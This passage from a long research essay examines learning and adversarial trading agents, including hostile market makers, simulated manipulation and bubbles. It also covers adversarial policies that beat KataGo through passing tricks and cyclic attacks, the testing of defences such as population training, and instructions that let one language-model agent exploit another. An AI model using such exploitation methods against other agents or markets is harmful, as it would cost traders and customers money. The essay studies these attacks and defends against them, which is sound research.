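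Such a loophole may not explain all of the manipulation in either study, because herd-following investors can also supply real profits to a manipulator, as the feedback traders did in the earlier example. A researcher can check by removing those investors from the simulation. If the agent still profits from moving the price up and down, the profit comes from the pricing rule.

### Losses in an agent's account and stress in the market

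*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, October 2026) seems to link manipulation directly to market stress. The researchers trained agents to trade three cryptocurrencies and compared a "rational" agent that avoids risk, a "manipulator", and a "herd-follower" that chases recent price trends. The manipulators had the fewest but longest episodes of stress, while the herd-followers had the most frequent and shortest.

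However, the agents never traded with each other. Each one learned separately from recorded hourly prices, which its trades could not change. The "stress" measure counted how often an agent lost more than 2% in an hour. The experiment therefore could not have detected any effect on the market.

The manipulator could not manipulate anything either. At each step, an agent chooses to have none, half or all of its money invested, a share written as e. Its basic reward is

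(e·R − c·|change in e|)/σ − λ·e·(1 in a crash, otherwise 0),

where R is the asset's return over the next hour, c is the cost of trading, σ is recent volatility and λ sets the penalty for being invested during a crash. The manipulator gets an additional reward proportional to |change in e|, and cares more about the near future. It is really an agent that the researchers paid to trade often. Aldridge and colleagues describe it as a stylised stand-in for traders who run ahead of other people's orders or trade with themselves to create false activity.

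Differences in how much each agent had invested could account for much of the result. An agent with half its money invested loses 2% in an hour only if the price falls by about 4%. An agent that often moves in and out of the market will miss some of the falls. Over the full two years of data, the cryptocurrencies themselves fell by more than 2% in 1.6% to 3.5% of hours, and these episodes lasted 1.1 hours on average.

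The finding about persistence is weaker still. Aldridge and colleagues judged the length of each episode by eye from charts that count the bad hours in the previous 24, so a single bad hour remains visible for a whole day. The longest episodes occurred mainly around one crash near the end of a test of about 1,750 hours. They describe five training runs for each agent in the method, but say in the results section that the findings come from one. They present the results as a reason for further tests, and propose putting all the agents in a shared order book.

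*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) studies the question theoretically, with agents whose trades do affect prices. It proves that a herd-follower's own episodes of stress can last at most two steps when it trades in halves, probably because a herd-follower that sells half its position after each fall is out of the market after two. But its selling pushes the price down further, so herd-followers make stress last longer for the market as a whole. Measurements of their own returns would miss this effect.

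The theory also implies that rational agents can stabilise the market only if something else pulls prices back, such as market makers or arbitrage with another market. But market makers may leave: as more money goes into trend-chasing, their number changes gradually at first and then drops suddenly. They return only when trend-chasing falls well below the level at which they left, so a market could remain hard to trade in after the original disturbance has passed.

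These predictions come from a model and still need testing on market data. They also shift some of the blame to trend-followers, who in this theory, as in the bubble experiments, turn a disturbance into a large movement. A learning exploiter may start the movement or profit from it, but the market would have the same weakness without the exploiter.

### Victims who can change their behaviour

Most of these victims follow fixed rules. The trader with the large order keeps to a schedule, feedback traders buy after every rise, and herd-following investors copy other investors. An agent can exploit them indefinitely because they never learn from their losses.

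Real traders might adapt to being exploited. In the simplified bubble example, feedback traders with β = 1.5 lose 225 cents each time. They could protect themselves while still following trends. If they reduced their response by just over a third, to below 1, speculators would no longer gain from creating a bubble. Jafree and colleagues suggest similar defences for large orders, such as pausing or changing the schedule when costs begin to rise, but have not tested them.

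Traders may still be slow to adapt, because a trend-follower who loses money in a crash cannot easily tell whether another trader caused it, and new investors can replace those who have learned to be careful. The danger also depends on how many traders use similar rules. A single trend-follower offers little profit, but thousands who react to the same rise can move the market.

An exploiter might also avoid provoking its victim into changing strategy. In the earlier example, two market makers compete for 100 investors, and here the victim always quotes wide. Its rival earns 200 cents a round by quoting narrow and 150 by also quoting wide.

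Suppose the victim's owner notices the losses after n rounds and makes it quote narrow from then on. The rival's best reply is still to quote narrow, so each then earns 100 cents a round. Over N rounds, undercutting gives the rival

200n + 100(N − n) = 100(N + n),

compared with 150N if it quotes wide throughout. Undercutting is worth more only if n is greater than N/2, which means that the owner takes more than half the total time to react. With 100 rounds and an owner who reacts after 20, undercutting earns 12,000 cents and quoting wide earns 15,000.

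A rival that understands the victim's pricing rule may choose to leave the victim with a good profit. The victim's owner then has no reason to intervene, and investors keep paying a wider spread. Prices are stable, but the victim's ability to adapt has led the rival to impose a hidden cost on customers instead of exploiting the victim.

An agent rewarded only for its victim's losses would gain nothing by sparing it in this way. The hostile market maker that Wang and colleagues trained kept competing for its victim's customers, and those customers paid a narrower spread.

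## The case that a hostile competitor can improve a market

A market maker can hurt a rival by taking its customers, most simply by offering them a better price. An agent trained only to make its rival lose may therefore leave customers better off. The main evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Wang and colleagues at King's College London trained several market makers and let them compete.

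### Four market makers

Wang and colleagues first trained an environment adversary, then trained a market maker, A, in the conditions the adversary created. Finally, they froze A and trained three competitors against it, one at a time. B1 seeks its own profit, B2 is the hostile maker with the pure-harm reward, and B★ is the hybrid that chooses how much weight to give its own profit.

Finally, they tested the makers alone and in pairs under fixed market conditions. When B2 faced B1, B2's target became B1's profit. In the table, profits are in the simulator's units, and the average spread gives both makers equal weight. The "spread paid", calculated from the published figures, weights each maker's spread by its share of trades.

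| Makers | Profits | Second maker's share of trades | Average spread | Spread paid | Steps in which both lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 506 | – | 4.96 | 4.96 | – |
| A and B1 | 193, 275 | 63% | 4.62 | 4.53 | 10.4% |
| A and B2 | 81, 261 | 84% | 4.01 | 3.30 | 15.3% |
| A and B★ | 172, 285 | 67% | 4.63 | 4.49 | 10.7% |
| B1 and a copy | 219, 223 | 50% | 4.24 | 4.24 | 12.1% |
| B1 and B2 | 105, 234 | 76% | 3.65 | 3.29 | 14.9% |
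| B1 and B★ | 215, 219 | 53% | 4.28 | 4.28 | 11.5% |

The average spread understates how much B2 helped customers, because five out of six customers traded with B2 and paid its narrower spread. An ordinary competitor trading alongside A lowered the spread customers paid by 0.43, while the hostile one lowered it by 1.66.

Hostility also cost B2 very little. Against A, B2 earned 14 less than B1 did and reduced A's profit by a further 111, so it gave up about 12 cents for each extra dollar of harm. Against B1, B2 earned slightly more than a second copy of B1 did. B1 had trained only against A and had evidently not learned the most profitable way to compete with a maker like itself.

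### Where the lost profit went

A and B2 together earned 342, compared with 467 for A and B1. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that constant hostile pressure can reduce the total value a market creates. But the makers served at least 99.7% of orders in every pairing, so the market did not lose trade. The makers' combined profit and the spread paid both fell by 27%, so customers received almost exactly what the makers lost.

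Shared losses rose from 10.4% to 15.3% of steps, but price volatility was identical in every pairing, so the price did not become less stable. The simulator divides each batch of orders evenly between buyers and sellers, and any order left over is a sale. The makers therefore accumulate stock during an episode and tend to lose money together when the price falls. With B2 in the market, they earn less from the spread to offset these losses, which would make shared losses more common without any new danger to the market.

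A market maker with thin profits may still be less able to survive a real shock. The experiment can't measure that danger because its market makers have no minimum capital and never go bankrupt.

### What the simulator rules out

The asset's price follows a random process that no agent can influence, so B2 cannot start a bubble, push the price down after selling to A, or mislead anyone by moving the price. It can attack A only by quoting, and a quote can take A's customers only if it is better than A's. The experiment shows how much a hostile maker can improve prices under these rules, but the rules exclude the kinds of harm that worry critics.

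Customers in this market also accept almost any price. A lone maker served more than 99% of orders with a spread of nearly 5, so it had little reason to quote a narrower one. A learned to trade without competitors and barely changed its quotes when they arrived. Its quotes averaged 2.48 from the mid price when it traded alone and 2.52 when it traded beside B2. A never observes B2's quotes, so the small difference probably comes from A holding less inventory when B2 takes most of its orders. Wang and colleagues instead describe it as a retreat into caution.

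A victim that could learn might narrow its own spread in response, which would help customers further, or it might widen its spread and give up. Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, studied market makers that learn together and see each other's recent quotes. One maker received a private signal about where the price was heading. As the signal improved from nearly useless to perfect, that maker narrowed its average spread from 2.56 to 2.29. The others' spread hardly moved, from 2.62 to 2.59, although their rival had become better at avoiding trades that would lose money.

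The uninformed makers narrowed their spread by 0.11 in a version with much less competition from other standing offers, and they did not significantly widen it in any version. These results suggest that a learning victim would hold or narrow its spread. However, Oberle and colleagues' informed maker seeks profit, and a rival that aims only to harm the victim might quote so aggressively that the victim does better by withdrawing.

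Better quotes help only if customers reach the dealers offering them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, simulated ten learning dealers in a market that normally divides customers equally, whatever the dealers quote, so a dealer gains nothing by undercutting the others. Under an alternative rule, the trading venue sometimes announces in advance that it will send more customers to dealers with tighter quotes. A dealer that undercuts the other nine by three price steps can then get about half the customers instead of a tenth.

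When the venue concentrated the rule in calm periods, customers' costs fell in those periods but rose in risky ones. Compared with applying the rule at random times, this was worthwhile only if the venue valued savings in calm periods more than 1.38 times as highly as savings in risky ones. When the researchers gave each dealer the customers that another dealer's quote had earned, most of the incentive to quote well disappeared and calm-period costs rose. Wang and colleagues tested their market makers in a single set of conditions, so their average spread would not have shown a similar trade-off between calm and risky periods.

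B2 also faces no informed customers. Doing harm costs it little, but that cost might rise sharply if its narrow spread had to cover losses to such customers.

### An easy test of robustness

Wang and colleagues also tested A in the market controlled by the environment adversary. A's profit rose by 24%, from 506 to 626, which they take as evidence of robustness. This is weak evidence, because the adversary didn't make trading harder for A.

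The drop in the number of steps without an order, from 27 to about 17, explains what happened. With 200 steps and orders arriving at random, these counts imply that the average rose 24%, from 2.0 orders per step in the fixed market to 2.47 in the adversary's market. The adversary had raised the order rate almost to its upper limit. This may have hurt the rule-based maker it trained against, whose reward included a penalty for inventory, but it gave A more customers. B1, which never trained in the adversary's market, made 23% more profit there.

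The reported Sharpe ratio is no better evidence. It is a maker's average running profit during the episode divided by the standard deviation of that profit. For a profit that rises steadily from 0 to W, the average is W/2 and the standard deviation is W/√12, so the ratio is √3, or about 1.73, however large W is. A's reported ratios were 1.749 in the fixed market and 1.746 in the adversary's. The stable ratio therefore reflects steady accumulation of profit and is little evidence of how well A controlled risk.

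### Rivalry instead of collusion

Economic theory offers a reason to expect hostile competition to lower prices. *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot* (2025) describes a result called Schaffer's paradox, in which firms that compete to outperform each other end up with no profit at all. Suppose two firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂ at a cost of c per unit, and the price is P = 1 − q₁ − q₂. If the first firm's reward is its lead over the second, it maximises

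(P − c)(q₁ − q₂).

If firm 1 produces slightly more, each extra unit adds P − c to its profit lead over firm 2, but the resulting drop in price reduces that lead by q₁ − q₂. When the firms produce equal amounts, the lower price doesn't change the lead because it hurts both equally. Each firm therefore keeps expanding until P = c. Two firms interested only in their own profit would stop while the price was still (1 − c)/3 above cost.

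The lead is the weighted mix with equal weights on one's own profit and the rival's loss. For a general weight w on its own profit, if both firms have the same reward, they settle where

w(P − c) = (2w − 1)q.

At w = 0.7, the gap between price and cost is about 22% of 1 − c, so even modest hostility lowers the price considerably.

B★ learned weights of 0.697 against A and 0.695 against B1, but customers gained much less than this calculation implies. They paid a spread of 4.49 when B★ competed with A, only 0.04 less than when B★ competed with B1. B★ behaved much like an ordinary profit-seeker: its quotes averaged 2.10 from the mid price, close to B1's 2.13, whereas the earlier quoting example gives a best quote of about 1.73 at w = 0.7. One difference from the theory is that A did not share B★'s mixed reward. As noted earlier, a learned weight above one half is also weak evidence of self-interest.

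Wang and colleagues prefer B★ because it takes market share while leaving its competitors with healthier profits. But B2 is much better for customers, who can end up paying for a design that protects every market maker's profit.

A hostile market maker is also poorly suited to collusion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies tacit collusion as the leading concern about learning agents in markets, and Dou, Goldstein and Ji's speculators learned to hold back together. B2 would gain nothing from such restraint, because its reward falls whenever its partner earns more.

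Wang and colleagues found no collusion even between profit-seeking market makers, and suggest that this is because the agents cannot manipulate the asset's price. But makers can collude without manipulating the price, by keeping their spreads wide. A more likely reason is that each maker trained against a frozen opponent and never saw its quotes, so it had no opportunity to learn that undercutting brings retaliation. The experiment therefore cannot show that market makers would avoid collusion if they adapted to each other.

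### If the victim leaves

A price war may help customers while it lasts and hurt them later. In Wang and colleagues' market, A earns 81 against B2 and never leaves. If A needed to earn 150 to stay in business, it could survive against B1 but not against B2.

Suppose A leaves, and the remaining maker charges the 4.96 that A charged when alone. Customers would have paid 4.53 with an ordinary competitor. Compared with that, they save 1.23 on each round trip while B2 is fighting A and pay 0.43 more once A has gone. With steady trading, they save money overall if the fight lasts more than about a quarter of the whole period. A new competitor would increase their savings by shortening the expensive phase.

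Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, studied learning firms that can drive each other out. A firm with demand D, price p and unit cost c sells D − p units and earns (p − c)(D − p). Its demand in the next round is

D + average price − p.

No firm may price below cost. If two firms each have a demand of 10 and one charges 5 while the other charges 7, demand rises to 11 for the cheaper firm and falls to 9 for the other. A firm whose demand falls below its unit cost must leave, and the survivors take over its customers.

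When the firms' costs differed, they learned *predatory pricing*, cutting prices to force a rival out and raising them afterwards. The firms' only goal was profit, so they had a reason to stop cutting prices once the rival had gone. Pieroth and colleagues checked that the learned strategies were close to a Nash equilibrium, so the predatory pricing was not merely a failure of training.

Predation sometimes improved overall welfare in their model. The benefit of low early prices could outweigh the harm of high later ones, and the firm that left was usually the less efficient one. The model covers ordinary goods and ends after a fixed number of rounds, which limits how long surviving firms can charge more. In a financial market, traders could also have fewer offers during a crisis if a market maker had left, a harm the model does not include.

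### More volatility, but better-off investors

A learning trader that moves the price can also help others. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, analyse a market with a large Q-learning trader and many rational investors. The learner is not hostile and does not plan ahead. It keeps a number, Q, for how much better buying has been than selling, and updates it after each return R:

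Q ← (1 − α)Q + 2αR.

The learning rate is α. If Q starts at 0 and α is 0.1, a return of 1 raises Q to 0.2. A higher Q leads the learner to buy more, which pushes the price up further, so the learner itself acts somewhat like a feedback trader. If σ₀ is the price volatility without the learner and Π′ is how much the price rises when Q rises by one, volatility becomes

σ₀ / (1 − 2αΠ′).

When 2αΠ′ is one half, volatility doubles. As 2αΠ′ approaches one, volatility grows without limit.

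Investors can still gain because some of them trade to reduce a risk they already have. When more of them want to sell than buy, the price falls and the agent learns that buying is profitable. By buying, it takes on some of their risk.

A simplified example shows who benefits. Suppose 75 investors each need to sell one unit of an asset worth 100 cents, and 25 others are willing to hold it. The holders dislike risk, so each requires a discount per unit equal to 5/3 of a cent times the number of units they hold. A learning agent that ignores risk then buys 15 of the 75 units.

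| | Without the learner | With the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Units held by each of the 25 holders | 3 | 2.4 |
| Price in cents | 95 | 96 |
| Total discount the sellers accept | 375 | 300 |
| Holders' gain, after allowing for risk | 187.5 | 120 |
| Learner's profit | 0 | 60 |

The sellers gain 75 cents and the holders lose 67.5, so investors as a group gain 7.5 while the learner earns 60. The learner competes with the holders much as B2 competes with A, and the sellers get a better price.

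This example leaves out the extra volatility. If the learner's trading raised the variance of the price by a quarter, the holders would again demand a discount of 5 cents and the sellers would gain nothing. In Banerjee and Szydlowski's model, investors can make up for such losses because they understand how the learner trades and can profit by anticipating it. In the paper's numerical examples, average investor gains rise as the learner becomes larger, even though volatility also rises. Investors who compete with the learner to take on risk can still lose.

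Banerjee and Szydlowski conclude that blanket limits on algorithmic trading may be misguided. Their result is a good reason not to treat volatility as a direct measure of harm. But it depends on investors being able to work out the learner's settings from market prices. Traders who follow recent returns could not protect themselves this way, and their buying would add to the feedback.

### Better quotes or price impact

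The favourable results and the bubble experiments rest on different assumptions about how one trader can hurt another. B2 can only quote prices, so to take a customer from A it has to offer that customer a better price, and A's loss is the customer's gain. In the simplified bubble example, the speculators instead use price impact to profit at the feedback traders' expense. Hostility does not explain the difference, since B2's goal is to cause harm and the speculators' goal is only to profit.

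A trader isn't harmful just because it moves the price. Banerjee and Szydlowski's learner moves the price, but it trades with investors who understand why. The speculators' strategy is profitable only when enough traders follow the price.

A real market maker can both quote prices and move them, so it could undercut a rival for most of the day and then push the price against the rival's inventory. An agent that counts its own profit would weigh such manipulation against undercutting, which cost B2 only 12 cents per extra dollar of harm. An agent with B2's reward ignores its own costs and would choose whichever method hurt its rival most. Researchers could test which method B2 chooses by letting orders move the mid price in Wang and colleagues' simulator and adding customers who follow price trends. If B2 still undercut A rather than manipulating the price, the case for hostile competition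 would be much stronger.

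## Whether defence against one adversary protects against the next

Retraining a trading agent until an adversary can no longer beat it shows only that one attack now fails. An attacker can still train a new adversary against the retrained agent. Researchers who use adversaries to harden agents expect much of the protection to carry over, while sceptics expect the new adversary to find another weakness.

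In a two-player zero-sum game, only a policy at or near equilibrium is safe from every opponent. Any other policy can be exploited, even if nobody has yet trained an opponent to do it. Retraining a policy against one adversary makes it play well against that adversary, but the retrained policy may still be far from equilibrium.

### How retraining can move a weakness

Suppose a trading agent can follow one of three signals: the order book, recent trades or the price trend. An adversary can fake one signal at a time. The agent earns $3 if it follows a genuine signal and loses $3 if it follows the fake one. In equilibrium, both sides choose each signal with probability 1/3, and the agent earns $1 on average.

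An agent that always follows the order book loses $3 to an adversary that fakes the order book, so its exploitability is $4. If retraining makes it always follow recent trades instead, it earns $3 against the old adversary, which looks like an improvement of $6. But a new adversary can fake recent trades and take $3, so the agent's exploitability is still $4.

Training against more adversaries doesn't automatically help. An agent trained against the first two learns to follow the price trend, which a third adversary can fake. An agent trained against all three in equal numbers earns $1 on average whichever signal it follows, so it has no reason to vary its choice. Varying it would help only against an opponent that adapts.

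Gleave and colleagues' fine-tuned runner had a similar problem, as it beat its old adversary but lost to new ones. However, their victims were simulated robots of modest ability, and a much stronger agent might have had fewer weaknesses.

### The attack on KataGo

Go is a good place to look for such an agent, because it is a two-player zero-sum game that programs play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in *visits* per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

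The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It trained in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers therefore needed to be able to run the network, but they didn't need to inspect its internals.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

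The researchers repeated the attack against the defended program, and the new adversary learned a different strategy. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. This *cyclic attack* won 95.7% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. Against the original KataGo, it won 72% at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

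The cyclic adversary loses to amateurs, so it was not beating KataGo through general skill at Go. People can also copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in the middle of a cyclic attack. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a version released the following May, at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as its original training. It won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

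### Three defences for Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They took newer versions of KataGo that had trained on more attack positions, put another copy through nine rounds of adversarial training, and built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each finished program.

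| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
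| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. More search helped KataGo against some attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, reports that one cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

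The nine-round defence most closely resembles how researchers harden trading agents. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. The final victim beat all eight earlier adversaries it had trained against. But an adversary that had never played the earlier victims beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computing as the victim. The new attack differed mainly in the shape of the stones around and inside the ring, and people find all the variants about equally easy to defend against.

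The training still gave some protection. The separate adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original cyclic adversary had won 97% at the same number of visits against a KataGo without the defence. To win often at high levels of search, Tseng and colleagues needed the last adversary in the series, which used 26% as much computing as its victim.

Three of the victims in the series looked robust at first because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. The last adversary then beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

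"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" reports that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and suggests that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Collecting the attacks takes much more computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the victim to resist them.

### Noise, other traders and money

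One difference between markets and Go is that trading profits are noisy, which helps both attacker and defender. Suppose an attack costs a trading agent $100 a day, and its daily profit normally varies with a standard deviation of $1,000. After n days, the uncertainty in its average daily profit is 1,000/√n dollars, so it takes about 400 days for the loss to reach twice the uncertainty. The agent's owner may be slow to notice the attack, but an attacker learning in the real market would be just as slow to find out what works.

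Another difference is the presence of other traders. Equilibrium play guarantees a player's result only in a two-player zero-sum game. In the earlier example of two market makers, a rival that sold below fair value left the victim with nothing, whatever the victim quoted, so retraining the victim can't help. The victim's only protection is that the rival loses money by selling below fair value.

A defence can be useful in a market even if it only makes attacks more expensive. Unlike a Go adversary in its practice games, a trading adversary loses money when it makes mistakes. *Adversarial trading* (2021) describes a simulated market with 40 investors and a market maker. The market maker's median profit fell when an agent placing random orders joined the market, and it fell further when an adversary joined instead. But the adversary lost about 50,000 on average.

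### Training against a growing population

One way to prepare for new adversaries is to keep the old ones and add more. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. The researcher saves every policy that either side has learned, simulates games between these policies to estimate the payoffs, and finds an equilibrium among them. Each side then trains a best response to the other's equilibrium mix and adds it to the collection.

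The table shows the agent's average earnings, in dollars, when a simplified version in which the sides take turns is applied to the example with three signals.

| Agent can follow | Adversary can fake | Agent's equilibrium choice | Result against known fakes | Result against worst possible fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Book | Book | −3 | −3 |
| Book, trades | Book | Trades | 3 | −3 |
| Book, trades | Book, trades | Half book, half trades | 0 | 0 |
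| Book, trades, trend | Book, trades | Trend | 3 | −3 |
| Book, trades, trend | Book, trades, trend | One third each | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth row, the agent looks excellent against every known attack but is more exploitable than in the third. It reaches equilibrium only in the last row, by mixing its saved policies. Its latest policy alone would still be exploitable.

PSRO's mix of policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, as *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) notes. With more players, there may be several equilibria, and a policy trained for one may do badly in another. The number of policy combinations to simulate also grows quickly, from 400 for two traders with 20 saved policies each to about ten trillion for ten such traders.

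Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler kind of population training against freshly trained adversaries in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. In a game of laser tag, they trained some agents by self-play and others against as many as 80 opponents that were also learning. On average, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps to outperform the self-play agents, and almost twice as many to outperform those trained against 80 opponents. But the defence used 81 times as much computing as self-play, about two billion steps, so the attack used less than 1.5% as much as the defence. Adversaries that trained for longer beat the population-trained agents on average.

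In a second game, training against two opponents protected an agent about as well as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many different strategies a game allows. Attacks in this game worked only after they added a channel for messages that had no effect on play. Traders can send similar messages by placing orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts. A market with many ways to do this might require training against a large population of opponents.

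More recent experiments also suggest that training against a population of adversaries protects better than training against one. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), agents share a limited resource, and exploitability ranges from 1 (a fair outcome) to 6 (no protection). Agents scored 1.90 to 2.24 after training against one fixed adversary and 1.20 to 1.51 after training against a growing pool of learned exploiters. However, a simple opponent that always claimed the resource did more damage than the trained exploiter when competition was strong. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PSRO and a related method made agents in a fighting game harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with well-timed low kicks.

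Training against a population of opponents may not account for all of an agent's gain in robustness. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods in five large games where exploitability can be calculated exactly. Over more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on the same ideas as PSRO did no better than ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO. Researchers who attribute a trading agent's improved safety to population training should therefore compare it with a well-tuned simple method.

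Some work on language models is more encouraging. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), models trained to protect the interests of the people they represent kept more than 80% of their improvement against an unfamiliar opponent, although nobody had trained that opponent to exploit them. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models trained alongside learned attackers also became more robust in tests outside their training.

### A defence with a guarantee

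Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, offer a mathematical guarantee. They measure a victim policy ν by its result against the worst adversary α:

Expl(ν) = −min_α V(ν, α),

where V is the victim's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. This measure leaves out the equilibrium value, which is the same for every victim policy, so it ranks policies in the same order as exploitability.

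In each round, like Zhang and colleagues, they train the adversary fully and then improve the victim by one small step. The victim never has time to specialise against an outdated adversary. After T rounds, the average of Expl over the victim's policies satisfies

average Expl ≤ lowest possible Expl + δ.

The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the permitted error, so halving δ quadruples it. At the end, the method randomly picks one of the victim's policies from the whole run, because the guarantee covers the average and not the last policy.

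Training an adversary fully in every round takes a lot of computation. Training both sides at once, with much larger steps for the adversary, takes less. The victim's step size is proportional to δ⁸ and the adversary's to δ⁴, so with δ = 0.1 and equal constants of proportionality, the adversary's steps are 10,000 times larger.

The proof assumes that a policy is a table with separate probabilities for every state. Spooner and Savani's market maker observes only its inventory, which has 101 possible values, and the time step, which has 200, so the table would need 20,200 rows for each side. The trading agents that Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked observe 45 numbers, so the table would need 10⁴⁵ rows even if each number could take only ten values. The proof does not cover neural networks, which avoid the need for such a table.

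Training must also start often enough in the states that play reaches. The number of rounds depends on a *mismatch coefficient*, which compares how often play reaches each state with how often training starts there. If every episode starts with no inventory but play leads to large holdings, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee sets no limit on the number of rounds. Starting some episodes with large holdings would help. KataGo's developer did something similar by starting some games in the middle of an attack.

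The guarantee also covers only one attacker, or several acting together, whose sole aim is to reduce the victim's reward. Markets usually have several independent, self-interested attackers, a case Liu and colleagues leave to future work. If an adversary can always take a loss to undercut the victim, even the most robust policy may earn nothing.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated sumo robots, which the proof does not cover. They froze the trained victims and trained new attackers against them. The attackers did worse against victims trained with the fast-learning adversary than against victims trained by self-play or with both sides learning at the same speed.

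### Robustness and inactivity

An agent can also withstand attacks by doing very little. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, tested 13 trading agents based on language models, although one of the 13 seems to be a second version of the same model with extended reasoning. The agents traded cryptocurrencies using historical prices at four levels of manipulation: clean prices, random noise, misleading price patterns, and false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score, out of 100, combines returns, Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades and the largest fall in value. These are four of the results:

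| Model | Clean prices | Random noise | Misleading patterns | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

Eight of the 13 agents, including Grok 4.1 Fast, scored about 33 at every level. Yuan and colleagues think these agents probably hardly traded, or bought once and held. They infer this from the flat scores and give no count of trades. GPT-5.2's scores were also steady but higher, which looks more like real robustness. Gemma3-27B had the best score on clean prices but lost 28 points when prices were noisy. Each agent completed only six cryptocurrency tasks, once each, so differences between models may be due to chance.

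A researcher who measures only how far an agent's score falls under attack will rate an agent that never trades as perfectly robust. Exploitability avoids this mistake. In the earlier example of two market makers, equilibrium play earns the victim 100 cents. A maker that never trades earns nothing against any rival, so its exploitability is 100 cents, the same as for a maker that always quotes wide and loses every customer.

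The manipulations in TraderBench were also scripted in advance and did not adapt to each agent, so even GPT-5.2's steady scores can't show how the model would perform against an adversary trained to exploit it.

### A test for trading agents

The Go and sumo studies suggest a test that could settle the question for trading agents:

1. Harden one agent by adversarial training. Use the same amount of computing to train others in random markets and with an ordinary inventory penalty.
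2. Freeze all the agents.
3. Train new adversaries from scratch against each agent, using as much computing as the agent's own training did.
4. Report each agent's profit without an attack, its exploitability, and the adversaries' own profits or losses.

In a complex market, nobody knows how much equilibrium play would earn, so exploitability can't be calculated exactly. But if the agents being compared have the same role in the same zero-sum game, the unknown amount is the same for all of them. So if one agent earns $20 more than another when each faces its own adversary, its exploitability is $20 lower, provided each adversary has found the worst attack on its target.

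Finding the worst attack takes many attempts. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 attackers, each with different training settings, against six defences in an experiment outside finance. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against others, so a fair test has to tune the attackers separately for each agent. The full evaluation used 2,328 attackers per agent. It reports the agent's lowest result and its average result against the most damaging few per cent of attackers, because an average over all attackers would hide the dangerous ones. The results of *Learning to Contest* are a reason to also include some simple, persistent attackers.

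Researchers already run basic versions of this test in other fields. *UACER* (2025) describes freezing a hardened control agent and training a dedicated adversary against it. The closest study of economic behaviour, *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), searched for instructions that would help one language-model agent profit from another whose behaviour was fixed. In one game, the two agents divide 100 units and each has a cost of 30. Against one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent's average profit rose from 20.5 to 65. It took 95 units, leaving the victim with a loss of 25, though the victim could have refused the deal and lost nothing. The researchers then wrote rules for the victims based on these games, and most of the earlier attacks stopped working. However, this result covers only attacks the researchers had already found, and the Go programs had also learned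 to resist known attacks.

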